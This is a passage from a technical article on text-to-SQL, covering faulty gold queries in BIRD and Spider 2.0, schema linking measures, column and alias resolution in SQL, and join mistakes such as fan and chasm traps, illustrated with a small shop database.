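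Many of the annotators' mistakes resemble the models'. In a database about an online forum, several gold queries look up a post's editors when the question asks about its author. In a student club's database, an event can have several budget rows, and the gold queries don't add them up. Four of the Spider 2.0-Snow answers contain a fan-out, where a join or the unpacking of a nested list repeats rows and the query doesn't remove the duplicates. More than half of the faulty examples in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the schema or the data.

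A second figure for Spider 2.0-Snow, 66.1%, comes from *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter version of the same work by Jin, Choi and colleagues. It found 80 faulty examples, using the questions as they stood before the maintainers clarified some of them in July 2025. The longer version used the answers as of August 2025 and found 76. The maintainers updated the gold queries again in October 2025, so neither figure describes the current set.

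Jin and colleagues also measured how the faults affect scores. They drew 100 BIRD development questions at random, found that 48 needed correction, and re-ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve improved and four got worse. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The ranking on the original 100 questions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set (1 means the same order), but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions.

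A hundred questions is a small sample, so systems a few points apart could swap places by chance. Still, 26 of CHESS's 38 apparent failures became correct answers after the researchers' revisions. In 12 of those, the researchers had changed only the gold query, and CHESS's original query matched the new one in 11. In five of the 12, the annotators had written COUNT without the DISTINCT that the question required. In the other 14, the researchers had also rewritten the question or its note, so part of the gain may come from clearer wording.

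Some systems lost points when the gold queries were corrected because they had made the same mistakes as the annotators. Six of OpenSearch-SQL's queries went from right to wrong when only the gold query changed, and four of them lacked the same DISTINCT. A system tuned on BIRD can pick up the annotators' habits and score well because of them.

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, by a Google team (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026), states in its abstract that over two-thirds of "generator failures" stem from flawed benchmark labels. This is based on 63 faulty examples in a sample of 90. The sample contained only gold queries that the team's own verifier (a program that judges a query without seeing a reference answer) had already rejected, so the proportion applies to suspicious gold queries and not to model failures in general.

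The 90 examples came from Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark called KaggleDBQA, in two halves:

- In 45 cases the verifier had rejected the gold query but accepted the model's query for the same question. The benchmark was at fault in 43 of them. One gold query, for a question about acres burned in North Carolina, filtered on New York.
- In the other 45 the verifier had rejected both queries. Here the benchmark was at fault in only 20, and many of the rest were the verifier's own mistakes.

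Cases where the verifier rejected both were about twice as common in the full data. Allowing for that, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that 674 of the 1,067 rejected gold queries were faulty, or 63%, with a 99% interval from 359 to 910. "Over two-thirds" is therefore slightly high even for this selected group. Several hundred is still a solid minimum for the number of faulty labels, because the team didn't look for faults among the gold queries that its verifier accepted.

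Four audits have now covered some or all of BIRD's development questions, and their answers range from 7% to 53%:

| Audit | Method | Faulty examples |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o flagged gold queries, people confirmed | 106 of 1,534 (7%) |
| Alrashed and colleagues | people checked a sample that a verifier had rejected | estimated 349 of 1,534 (23%) |
| Arcwise | SQL experts | 161 of 498 (32%) |
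| Jin and colleagues | agent running test queries, expert review, Arcwise's findings | 263 of 498 (53%) |

The audits that searched harder found more errors. GPT-4o only read the text of each query, while the o3 agent ran up to 30 rounds of checks against the data. The definition of an error also widened. Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as a fault, and 78 of their 263 examples have that problem, some along with other problems. Readers who think a good system should handle vague questions would accept a lower figure. But Jin and colleagues had to correct the SQL itself in 41 of the 100 examples they sampled at random, so the answer key contains many wrong answers even under a narrower definition.

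Shen and colleagues judged that 1,905 of their 4,602 failures, about 41%, were not the model's fault: the gold query was wrong, the question didn't make clear what to return, or the data violated the database's foreign-key rules. The proportion grows as models improve. When MAC-SQL used GPT-4o on Spider, they assigned 152 labels to such problems and only 108 to model errors. Richardson made no such correction, and some of the low accuracy on questions involving DISTINCT may come from annotators who used the keyword wrongly.

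### Wrong queries that match by luck

The opposite fault occurs when a wrong query returns the gold result by coincidence, so the error is not counted. The payments query from the shop matched only because every order had been paid in full. Alrashed and colleagues found a case in BIRD where the gold query itself is wrong but returns the right answer. The question asks how many cities are in Orange County, Virginia, and the gold query counts rows without removing duplicates. The answer is right because Orange County has no duplicate rows. The same query would return 36 for Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 different cities.

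A failure count can't include errors like these, since nobody reads the queries that pass. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for them. It translates the model's query and the gold query into logical formulas and gives both to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver looks for a database, with at most five rows per table, on which the two queries return different results. If it proves that none exists, the queries are equivalent up to that size, though they could still differ on a larger database. The method of Zhong and colleagues instead generated random databases and kept those that revealed differences between queries.

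Without added rules, the solver produces absurd databases, such as one with a district named 2147483648. A disagreement that appears only on impossible data means little, so the tool first derives rules from the benchmark's real database. A rule might be the range of a number, a fixed list of permitted values, or the fact that one column determines another. A language model then drops or loosens the rules that look accidental.

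One BIRD question asks about accounts in districts where the average income is more than $8,000 and at most $9,000. The model's query used "greater than 8000", and the gold query used BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000, which includes 8,000. The lowest income in the test database is 8,110, so both queries returned the same rows. The tool would have missed the difference if it had kept 8,110 as a fixed minimum. After the language model relaxed that rule, the solver built a district with an income of exactly 8,000, and the queries returned different results.

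Tremante and colleagues ran the tool on the queries of ten systems that had passed BIRD's normal test. Every system lost six to nine points. The leader fell from 71.32% to 63.43% and dropped to second place. Without the realism rules, the losses were 9 to 12 points.

The tool finds disagreements between the model's query and the gold query but doesn't show which is wrong. In the income example, the model's query was right and the gold query was wrong. BIRD has many faulty gold queries, so some of the six to nine points lost come from correct queries losing credit, and the losses don't equal the share of wrong queries that passed by luck. The tool can also miss wrong queries, because the solver could not handle 3% to 7% of the query pairs and can't find a disagreement that needs six rows in a table.

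Jin and colleagues corrected 100 questions and, for six of them, added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer match by luck. On average, 16.4 answers per system then changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. This suggests that BIRD's published labels understated these systems' accuracy more than they overstated it, though the clearer questions contributed to the gain.

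### Errors that turn up across the counts

The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues and from Shen and colleagues, because both removed faulty gold queries before counting errors. Choosing the wrong columns or tables is a common error in both studies, and in the samples of Lei and colleagues and of Pourreza and Rafiei. It remains common with GPT-4o, but the balance shifts from choosing the wrong table toward returning the wrong column or computing the wrong thing from it.

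Join errors also appear in every count detailed enough to show them. Wrong join conditions affect about 8% of Liu and colleagues' queries, close to the 8.3% for join errors on Spider 2.0. Shen and colleagues recorded 122 comparisons of unrelated columns, many of them in joins, but half of those came from CHESS and its missing keys. Unneeded tables are a separate problem, and in Liu and colleagues' data they are more common than missing tables (about 119 cases to 66).

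All four of these counts also include grouping and aggregation errors, though in smaller numbers. Shen and colleagues found 83 queries with the wrong aggregation structure, about 2% of their labels. Liu and colleagues found about 71 wrong aggregate functions, 94 missing GROUP BY, ORDER BY or HAVING (a filter on groups) clauses, and 37 unneeded ones.

Grouping errors are a small share of the failures partly because few benchmark questions require grouping. Only 69 of Richardson's 800 questions needed a GROUP BY, and the model got about 49 of those wrong. At a company where people mostly ask for totals by month or by region, grouping errors would probably make up a much larger share of the failures than in any of these counts.

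## Why do models choose the wrong table or column, or confuse two aliases?

Every sufficiently detailed count of text-to-SQL errors includes wrong tables and wrong columns, which are failures of schema linking. Some systems do the linking before they write any SQL, while others leave the model to do it as it writes. Aliases add another difficulty, because a model that has found the right columns still has to specify which table each one belongs to.

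### Linking one question

Suppose the shop's owner asks: "How much did Ana spend on 3 March?" Linking this question takes five steps.

1. Find the phrases that refer to something in the database: "how much ... spend", "Ana" and "3 March".
2. Compare them with the names and descriptions in the schema. "3 March" is a date, and order_date is the only date column. "Spend" matches no column name.
3. Compare them with the stored values. "Ana" appears in customers.name and not in products.name, which settles which name column to filter on.
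4. Choose among the candidates that remain. The columns orders.total, payments.amount and products.price all hold sums of money, and nothing in the schema shows which one counts as spending.
5. Add the columns that no phrase mentions but the joins need, here customer_id in both customers and orders.

Step 4 is the hard one. Ana's orders on 3 March and her payments for them both total 150, so a mistake there would go unnoticed until somebody paid for only part of an order.

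*DeepEye-SQL* (2025) describes a system that links the question to the schema in three ways and combines the results. The model lists the relevant tables and columns directly. It also writes a draft query, and the system extracts the tables and columns used there, which often include columns for complex joins or subqueries that the direct list misses. Finally, the system searches the stored values for the question's words.

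Models also make errors when they match values in a question to values stored in the database. *Comparison and Analysis of Value Linking in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Koukouvinis, Katsogiannis-Meimarakis and Koutrika, 2026) gives the example of a question about Italian restaurants in New York City. A system has to recognise "New York City" as a value and link it to a city column, not to "New York" in a state column. It also has to handle "NYC" or "Big Apple". If it filters on a string that the column doesn't contain, the query runs and returns no rows.

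Systems can find the phrases that refer to values in several ways, each with a drawback. Looking up every short run of words in the question misses little but is slow on a large database. Software that recognises names of people and places is faster but does worse in specialised fields. Asking a language model works across subjects but adds a model call to every question.

Spider and BIRD avoid much of this difficulty because their questions mostly spell values exactly as the database stores them. Koukouvinis and colleagues built a benchmark that changes the wording in 18 ways, including abbreviations, synonyms and different formatting. Existing systems' execution accuracy fell by up to 64% on it. Real users also abbreviate and misspell, so scores on Spider and BIRD probably overstate how well models handle values in practice.

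### Precision and recall

The gold query for the owner's earlier question, about the total value of each customer's orders, uses four columns: customers.customer_id, customers.name, orders.customer_id and orders.total. Suppose a linker (a program or model that does schema linking) selects five: customers.customer_id, customers.name, orders.total, products.price and payments.amount.

- Recall is the share of needed columns that the linker kept: 3 of 4, or 75%.
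- Precision is the share of kept columns that were needed: 3 of 5, or 60%.

Keeping the whole schema of 15 columns would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 27%.

Recall here is 75%, but the missing column, orders.customer_id, connects the two tables, so the model can't write the join unless it guesses the name. *AttnLink* (2026) therefore also reports strict recall, the share of questions for which the linker kept every needed column. In *EviLink*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared eight linking methods on Spider 2.0-Snow. One of them, APEX-SQL, kept 95% of the needed columns on average but kept all of them for only 82% of the questions.

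"Needed" here means "used by the gold query", because researchers get the list by parsing that query. If the gold query uses the wrong column, a linker that picks the right one scores lower. A linker can also score lower for picking the tables and columns for a different but equally correct query.

### What breaks the matching

Abbreviated and prefixed names are one cause. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 500 questions about TPC-H, a public benchmark database that models a supply chain. In their Oracle copy, each column name starts with letters that stand for its table, so the date of an order is O_ORDERDATE. With no schema in the prompt, the model got 12 questions right. The other 488 queries failed with an error, typically because they named a column that doesn't exist, such as O.ORDERDATE. The model had probably seen the column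 names in training, since TPC-H is widely used, but it still couldn't reproduce them reliably.

A handwritten schema hint raised accuracy to 62.0%. Prefixes in column names do little harm once the prompt includes them, because O_ORDERDATE still contains the words "order" and "date". A name such as amt2 would still be unclear even if the prompt listed the full schema.

Wide schemas are another cause. The average database in Spider 2.0-Snow has over 800 columns, according to *APEX-SQL* (2026). In a later version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues grouped 517 of the benchmark's questions by database size and measured strict recall for each group. All eight methods ran on the same model, GLM-5.1. The table shows recall for five of them, in percent.

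| Linking method | Up to 91 columns | 92 to 505 columns | 506 columns or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkAlign | 100.0 | 74.2 | 14.9 |
| AutoLink | 99.4 | 87.1 | 31.6 |
| RSL-SQL | 83.6 | 80.9 | 73.8 |
| APEX-SQL | 87.7 | 84.8 | 69.6 |
| EviLink | 98.3 | 92.7 | 88.1 |

LinkAlign never missed a column on the small databases but missed at least one for 85% of the questions on the large ones. The researchers developed EviLink and ran the competing methods themselves, which may have somewhat exaggerated its lead. This possible bias is less likely to explain why every method did worse on larger databases.

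The third cause is repeated column names. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a film database in which "name" could mean actor.name or director.name. Large databases also split one dataset into many tables with identical columns, for instance by date or region. APEX-SQL shortens the prompt by showing the columns once, followed by the names of all the tables that share them, but the model still has to pick the right tables from that list.

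### To prune or not to prune

Pruning means linking first and then giving the SQL-writing model only the selected part of the schema. Dropping a needed column is usually worse than keeping an extra one, because the SQL-writing model doesn't receive the dropped column and later steps usually can't restore it. An extra column adds some text to the prompt, and the model may use it by mistake.

Many linkers therefore keep whatever they are unsure of. EviLink has a model propose up to four ways of answering the question, each with its own tables and joins, and links each one separately. It keeps the columns that nearly all the proposals share. For columns that only some proposals use, an agent looks at sample values or runs small test queries, then discards the columns it can show to be irrelevant. It keeps any that are still undecided.

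With models that can read long prompts, one could skip pruning. *The Death of Schema Linking?* (Maamari et al., 2024) argued that strong models can do the linking themselves as long as the whole schema fits in the prompt. *LinkAlign* (2025) cites it for the view that a little irrelevant schema may not hurt the SQL much.

Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Schema Linking*, tested the question on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. Four models each answered with three versions of the schema: the full one, a pruned one, and a "perfect" one containing only the tables and columns in the gold query. To make the pruned version, a model chose tables and then columns within them, and then chose again starting from the columns. The system kept everything selected in either pass. Each model had one attempt per question, with no correction afterwards. The table gives execution accuracy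 in percent.

| Model | Full schema | Pruned schema | Perfect schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.70 | 51.11 | 56.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.09 | 57.86 | 60.69 |
| DeepSeek | 53.80 | 56.80 | 63.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 37.13 | 40.16 | 48.44 |

Pruning improved every model's score by 3 to 6 points, even though the linker dropped 7% to 15% of the needed columns. So extra columns distract models of this strength, and on BIRD they hurt results more than the missing columns did. The paper reports that pruning gave about half the improvement that a perfect schema would. That matches GPT-4o-mini (49%), but the share was 67% for Gemini and under a third for the other two models.

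Giving the four models a perfect schema, with every needed column and no others, removed only 18% to 22% of the failures that each model had with the full schema. The models still got 36% to 52% of the questions wrong.

Even that fifth may be an overestimate. The perfect schema is derived from the gold query, and many of BIRD's gold queries are faulty. When a gold query looks up a post's editors instead of its author, the perfect schema includes the editor column but not the author column. The model can then hardly avoid repeating the annotator's mistake, and its answer is marked correct.

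Keeping more of the needed columns can also take more model calls and time. Nahid and colleagues found that CHESS, a system that considers each column separately, kept 97% of the needed columns on BIRD but used 78 model calls and about 47 seconds per question. Their own method kept between 85% and 93% using six calls and 2.6 seconds.

BIRD's database schemas are small enough to fit in a prompt. A schema with hundreds or thousands of columns may not fit, and then it has to be pruned. None of these comparisons used the frontier models of late 2026, which are probably less affected by irrelevant columns than GPT-4o-mini was.

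### The perfect schema on enterprise databases

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 80 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow. They had Qwen3.6-27B write SQL from the schema chosen by each linking method and from a perfect schema. The model wrote three queries per question, revised them up to three times after seeing their results, and kept the one whose result won a vote.

With the perfect schema, the model answered 34 of the 80 questions correctly (42.5%). It answered 35 with EviLink's schema, 33 with APEX-SQL's, and 25 with the worst linker's. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-question differences between the perfect schema, EviLink and APEX-SQL are not meaningful. The sample is also small, so the margin of error on 34 out of 80 is about 11 points in each direction. Still, the model failed on more than half of the questions when it had all the columns in the reference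 query and no others.

Missing tables and columns can't explain those failures. The benchmark's queries are long and full of specialised functions, and a 27-billion-parameter model is far from the strongest available. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, as Jin and colleagues' audit of an earlier answer key suggests.

Even a perfect schema can be unhelpful, because it covers one way of answering the question and the model may use another. Most of Spider 2.0-Snow's gold queries are not public, so Zheng and colleagues had coding agents reconstruct the missing ones and check them against the official answers. They found a question about customers' spending for which the published query used payment records, while the reconstructed query added up item prices and freight charges. This is the same ambiguity as in the shop owner example. Zheng and colleagues warn that such pairs of queries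 are not necessarily equivalent.

The later version of the paper also gives results for the 95 questions whose published gold queries the researchers used unchanged. These show strict recall, precision and final accuracy side by side:

| Linking method | Strict recall (%) | Precision (%) | Correct answers out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA-SQL | 40.0 | 75.4 | 28 |
| ReFoRCE | 35.8 | 54.2 | 36 |
| APEX-SQL | 82.1 | 47.9 | 40 |
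| EviLink | 91.6 | 29.2 | 41 |
| DSR-SQL | 89.5 | 27.1 | 34 |
| RSL-SQL | 75.8 | 24.1 | 35 |
| LinkAlign | 68.4 | 8.7 | 32 |
| AutoLink | 85.3 | 8.5 | 31 |

Schema linking can fail by leaving out needed columns or by including too many unneeded ones. TA-SQL included the fewest unneeded columns, but most of its schemas lacked a needed table or column, and it came last. AutoLink kept every needed column for 85% of the questions but included so many others that it did hardly better. The two best methods had high strict recall and moderate precision.

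Linking scores are also only loosely connected to correct answers. DSR-SQL closely matched EviLink on both linking measures but produced seven fewer correct answers. ReFoRCE kept every gold column for 34 of the 95 questions, yet the model answered 36 correctly with its schemas, so at least two of those answers came from a schema that lacked a gold column. In one case, the gold query returned the titles of Stack Overflow posts, which the scoring ignored, so a query without them passed. Strict recall is useful for spotting linkers that drop needed columns, but it also counts some harmless omissions as failures.

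### Measuring how two similar columns differ

A linker can keep two similar columns, and the model may then pick the wrong one. *DexterSQL* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with statistics taken from the data. Its example is a BIRD database of patients with thrombosis, in which the Patient and Examination tables each have a Diagnosis column. The column in Patient holds each patient's final diagnosis, while the one in Examination holds a preliminary diagnosis for each examination. Both contain the same codes, such as SLE and PSS, so a model can't tell them apart from the column names and a few sample values.

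DexterSQL examines each database once, before any question arrives. It collects pairs of columns with similar names or contents and discards obvious ones, such as a foreign key and the primary key it points to. A language model then judges three times, with more information each time, whether a question could plausibly refer to either column. If at least two of the three judgments are yes, DexterSQL goes on to measure the pair.

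The system first measures the overlap between the two sets of distinct values. If keys connect the two tables, it also joins them and calculates coverage, fan-out and agreement. The table below shows these measurements for the paper's miniature version of the patient data (two patients, three examinations) and for two money columns in the shop.

| Measure | Definition | Patient and Examination: Diagnosis | orders.total and payments.amount |
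|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | distinct values in both columns ÷ distinct values in either | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Coverage | rows of the first table with a match ÷ all its rows | 2/2 = 1.0 | 3/3 = 1.0 |
| Fan-out | joined rows ÷ rows of the first table with a match | 3/2 = 1.5 | 4/3 ≈ 1.3 |
| Agreement | joined rows where the two values are equal ÷ all joined rows | 1/3 ≈ 0.3 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Fan-out shows that a patient can have several examinations, and agreement shows that the diagnoses from those examinations often differ from the one in the patient's record. The two Diagnosis columns are therefore not interchangeable, although an overlap of 1.0 alone would suggest that they are. In the shop, the same two measures show that an order can have several payments and that a payment is often smaller than the order's total.

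A language model turns these figures into a short note on what each column means and when to use it. For each question, another model call selects the relevant notes. If a note concerns two columns and the linker kept only one, the system adds the other.

Pramanik and colleagues ran the full system on BIRD's development questions with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It scored 70.4%, compared with 68.4% when the column analysis was switched off. The difference is only about 31 of 1,534 questions, so repeating the experiment could change it noticeably. Two other components, one that derives correction rules from past mistakes and one that drafts SQL from the grammar of the question, contributed similar amounts. With all three switched off, the score was 63.8%.

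Earlier error counts don't separate near-duplicate columns from other wrong columns, so these two points are among the few clues to how much harm near-duplicates do. They are probably an underestimate, since a note won't always correct the model's choice. On the other hand, BIRD's questions often come with a written hint that identifies the right column.

The system's linker kept 97.1% of the needed columns with 72.3% precision, the best of the six linkers in the paper on both measures. These scores are hard to compare between papers. AutoLink's average recall on the same BIRD questions is 74.4% in this paper but 99.8% in the one by Zheng and colleagues, who ran it with a different model.

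Statistics also can't determine what the person asking meant. They can show that payments.amount is often smaller than orders.total, but the shop's owner might have meant either when asking what Ana "spent".

### How SQL decides which table a column belongs to

A query can refer to a column by its name alone or with its table or alias, as in o.total. When the name is alone, the database first searches the tables in the FROM clause of the query where the name appears.

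- If exactly one of those tables has the column, the name refers to it.
- If two or more have it, the database stops with an error saying that the name is ambiguous.
- If none has it and the query sits inside another query, the database searches the tables of the surrounding query.

The last rule lets a subquery refer to the row that the outer query is currently checking, which is often useful. It also lets some mistakes through. Suppose the owner asks which customers have bought a product, and the model writes:

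```sql
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM products);
```

The products table has no customer_id column, so the name inside the brackets refers to customers.customer_id. When the database checks Ana, the subquery returns her own number, 1, once for every product on sale, so she passes the test. Ben and Cy pass for the same reason, and the query returns all three customers although Ben has never ordered anything. The same would happen in any shop with at least one product. With NOT IN, the query would return nobody.

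The correct query has to go through orders and order_lines to reach products. If the model had aliased products as p and written p.customer_id, the database would have rejected the query because products has no customer_id column, and the model would have had an error message to act on.

The opposite mistake happens when the nearer table does have the column:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT order_id FROM orders
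              WHERE customer_id = customer_id);
```

EXISTS is true if the subquery returns at least one row. The condition should compare the customer number in orders with the one in customers. But orders has its own customer_id column, so both names refer to that column, and the condition compares each value with itself. It is true for every order, so Ben appears in the answer again. Writing orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id would return only Ana and Cy.

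### Swapped aliases

Putting an alias in front of every column prevents both of these mistakes, but the alias itself can be wrong. The database rejects a wrong alias only if that alias's table has no column of the same name. If c stands for customers, c.total raises an error because customers has no total column. But customers and products both have a name column. A query for the products that Ana bought should return the product's name and filter on the customer's. With the two aliases swapped, the query looks for customers who bought a product called "Ana" and returns no rows, which the owner could easily take to mean that Ana bought nothing.

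Models often number their aliases T1, T2 and so on, which gives no clue to the table behind each one. This is most dangerous in a self-join, where a query joins a table to itself and both aliases have exactly the same columns. To find orders that were larger than another order by the same customer, a query can compare orders with orders:

```sql
SELECT T1.order_id
FROM orders AS T1
JOIN orders AS T2 ON T2.customer_id = T1.customer_id
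WHERE T1.total > T2.total;
```

This returns order 1, Ana's order for 100. Changing T1 to T2 in the first line returns order 2, her smaller order for 50. Swapping one alias for the other always gives legal SQL, so the database cannot detect the swap.

Few studies count alias errors separately. The closest figure is from Shen and colleagues, who counted queries that attribute a column to a table that lacks it. For the MAC-SQL system on BIRD, these fell from 9% of error labels with GPT-3.5 to 3% with GPT-4o, so stronger models seem to make this mistake less often. But this count covers only errors that stop a query from running. If the wrong table has a column of the same name, the query still runs, and an annotator would probably label the error as a wrong column, condition or join.

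Automatic checks also miss valid columns taken from the wrong table. Mishra and colleagues built one that works out which table each alias stands for and looks up every column in the database's catalogue. It changes O.ORDERDATE to O.O_ORDERDATE, for example, and for less predictable mistakes it sends the model a list of the invalid names. Together with an automatically generated schema listing, the check cut the share of queries that failed to run from 97.6% to 2.6%. Accuracy was 62.6%, almost the same as the 62.0% from the handwritten hint without the check. About 35% of the queries therefore ran without an error but returned the wrong answer. The check doesn't show how many of those used a valid column from the wrong table.

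## Why do models join the wrong tables, or too many?

A model that has found the right columns still has to connect the tables that hold them, and a question rarely names the connection. "Which products has Ana bought?" mentions a customer and some products. Those two tables share no key, so the query has to pass through orders and order_lines:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT p.product_id, p.name
FROM customers AS c
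JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
JOIN order_lines AS l ON l.order_id = o.order_id
JOIN products AS p ON p.product_id = l.product_id
WHERE c.name = 'Ana';
```

Each JOIN adds a table, specifies which columns to match, and determines what happens to rows without a match. A model can get any of these wrong, and it can also add a table the question doesn't need.

### Missing links, wrong keys and wrong join types

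The easiest table to miss is one that only links two others, because no word in the question points to it. *Is Table Retrieval a Solved Problem?* (Chen, Zhang and Roth, 2024) gives the example of a bank that wants to know which female account holders have both a credit card and a loan. A search by meaning finds the card, client and loan tables, which seem to cover the question, but none of them records which client holds which card. The query also needs a table that links clients to accounts, which the model can find only by looking at how the tables connect.

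If the link is missing, the model may match columns that don't belong together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two small tables. One lists two students, both in Boston. The other has three rows, each giving a teacher, a student and the city, also Boston. Matching on the student's number gives the three correct teacher-student pairs. Matching on city, which both tables also have, gives six rows: the three correct pairs, two repeats, and one that pairs a teacher with someone else's student.

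A join can also use only half of a key. Snowflake (2025) gives an example based on TPC-H, the supply-chain benchmark, where the stock table has one row for each combination of part and supplier. The faulty query adds up sales by part and supplier, then joins the totals to the stock table on the part number alone. This matches each supplier's sales with every supplier's stock of that part.

Choosing the wrong join type loses rows. Ben, who has no orders, vanishes from any inner join of customers to orders. He can vanish from a left join too. Suppose the owner asks how much each customer spent on 3 March:

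```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total)
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE o.order_date = '2026-03-03'
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name;
```

The left join keeps Ben with an empty (NULL) order date, but the WHERE condition removes him because an empty date doesn't equal 3 March. It also removes Cy, who ordered on the 4th, so the query returns only Ana. Moving the date condition into the ON clause returns all three customers, with NULL order dates for Ben and Cy.

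*Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) gives an example from a database of schools. The model used an inner join between the schools and their SAT results where a left join was needed to keep every eligible school. The paper describes a program for catching errors of this kind. Some developers try to prevent them with instructions. The agent in *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026), for example, builds a query step by step, and its prompt explains when to use each type of join.

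### Two routes to the same table

A join path can be wrong even when every join follows a real key. In a bank database from BIRD, the client and account tables both have a district_id column. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's query looks up the district of client 3541. The gold query joins client directly to district, but the model's query goes from client through a linking table and account to district, using four tables instead of two. If the client's district differs from the account's, the two queries give different answers.

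Another question about the same bank asks how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The model joined the client table to the account table by setting client_id equal to account_id, which pairs each client with whichever account has the same number. It also misspelled the branch and miscoded the gender, so the query returned 0. The gold query returns 26. With the spelling and gender code corrected, the model's query would return 23, an error that would be harder to catch than 0.

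Gong and colleagues treat the account table as redundant here because client links directly to district, but that is debatable. The question is where the clients opened their accounts, whereas the gold query counts clients by their own district. Joining through the account table on the right keys arguably fits the wording better. When two join paths are valid, the choice depends on what the question means, which annotators can also get wrong.

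### What an extra table does to the rows

The effect of over-joining depends on how many rows of the extra table match each row already in the result.

- If every row has exactly one match, nothing changes. Each order belongs to one customer, so joining customers to orders leaves three orders worth 180.
- If a row has no match, an inner join drops it. This is how Ben disappears.
- If a row has several matches, the join repeats it once for each. This is fan-out.

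A join from a foreign key to the primary key it points to can't repeat rows, and it loses rows only where the foreign key is null. A join in the opposite direction, such as from orders to order_lines, can both repeat and lose rows.

Many extra joins are harmless for this reason, but some ruin the result. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models on Text-to-SQL Synthesis* (Roberson, Kaki and Trivedi, 2024) describes a Spider question about which car models weigh less than average. The query needs the table car_names, which already contains the model names. The system, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also joined model_list, matching its modelid column to the model column in car_names. No rows matched, so the query returned nothing, while the gold query returned 230 rows. The join key was wrong, and matching the names in both tables would probably have given the right result.

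*SDE-SQL* (Xie, Dai and Jiang, 2025) lists unnecessary joins among five common reasons for an empty result. Fan-out is harder to spot than an empty result because it produces a figure that looks normal.

### Fan-out, worked through

The shop's revenue is the sum of the order totals, 100 + 50 + 30 = 180. If the model joins order_lines to orders before adding up, order 1's total of 100 appears three times because that order has three lines, and the sum becomes 300 + 50 + 30 = 380.

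Joining the payments as well makes things worse. Order 1 has three lines and two payments, and nothing connects a particular line to a particular payment, so the database returns every combination:

| Order | Line | Payment amount | Order total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | first | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | second | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | second | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | third | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | third | 40 | 100 |

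The other two orders each have one line and one payment, so each adds one row. The next table shows what the usual calculations return for each choice of tables.

| Tables joined | Rows | Sum of order totals | Count of lines | Sum of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orders | 3 | 180 | – | – |
| orders, order_lines | 5 | 380 | 5 | – |
| orders, payments | 4 | 280 | – | 180 |
| orders, order_lines, payments | 8 | 680 | 8 | 380 |
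| lines and payments each added up per order, then joined | 3 | 180 | 5 | 180 |

Practitioners call two of these patterns the fan trap and the chasm trap. A fan trap occurs when a query joins a table to its detail table and then sums a column from the less detailed one, as in the 380 for revenue. Figures from the detail table stay correct, so the count of five lines is right. A chasm trap occurs when a query joins a table to two of its detail tables. Each detail table then duplicates the other's rows, so even the payments total is wrong.

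Snowflake's engineers check for fan traps by treating sums, counts and averages as safe only on columns from the most detailed table in the join. MIN and MAX are safe on any column, since repeating a row doesn't change the smallest or largest value.

The usual fix is to aggregate each detail table first, down to one row per order, and join afterwards:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total), SUM(l.n), SUM(p.paid)
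FROM orders AS o
LEFT JOIN (SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS n
           FROM order_lines GROUP BY order_id) AS l
  ON l.order_id = o.order_id
LEFT JOIN (SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS paid
           FROM payments GROUP BY order_id) AS p
  ON p.order_id = o.order_id;
```

Each order now matches at most one row on either side, and the query returns 180, 5 and 180.

SUM(DISTINCT o.total) is an unreliable shortcut because it adds each different value only once, even when two orders have the same total. It works on the shop's current data, even in the eight-row join, because the three totals differ. If Ben then places his first order, for 50, revenue rises to 230, but SUM(DISTINCT) still gives 180 because it counts the two orders of 50 as one. A test run before Ben's order would have missed this error. COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) is safe because no two orders share a number. Similarly, in the BIRD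 patient database that Pramanik and colleagues analysed, a query that joins patients to their examinations should count distinct patient numbers instead of rows.

Snowflake's *Why Do We Need Semantic Views?* (2026) includes a faulty query that a strong language model wrote during the company's evaluations. The database was TPC-DS, a public benchmark that models a retailer. The query had to find the states with more than 500 million in combined catalogue and web sales in 2002, and count the customers in each. It joined customers to both sales tables at once. A customer with three catalogue purchases and four web purchases therefore produces twelve rows, and the query counts every purchase several times.

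The post calls this a fan trap, but the company's 2025 article uses "chasm trap" for the case where two sales tables both join to the customers table. The query uses the inflated totals only to decide which states pass the threshold. The answer doesn't show them, so a reader who knows the true sales figures would have no totals to check.

The post promotes a Snowflake product that prevents such errors. Neither the post nor the published error counts show how often models make them.

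### How often models add tables they don't need

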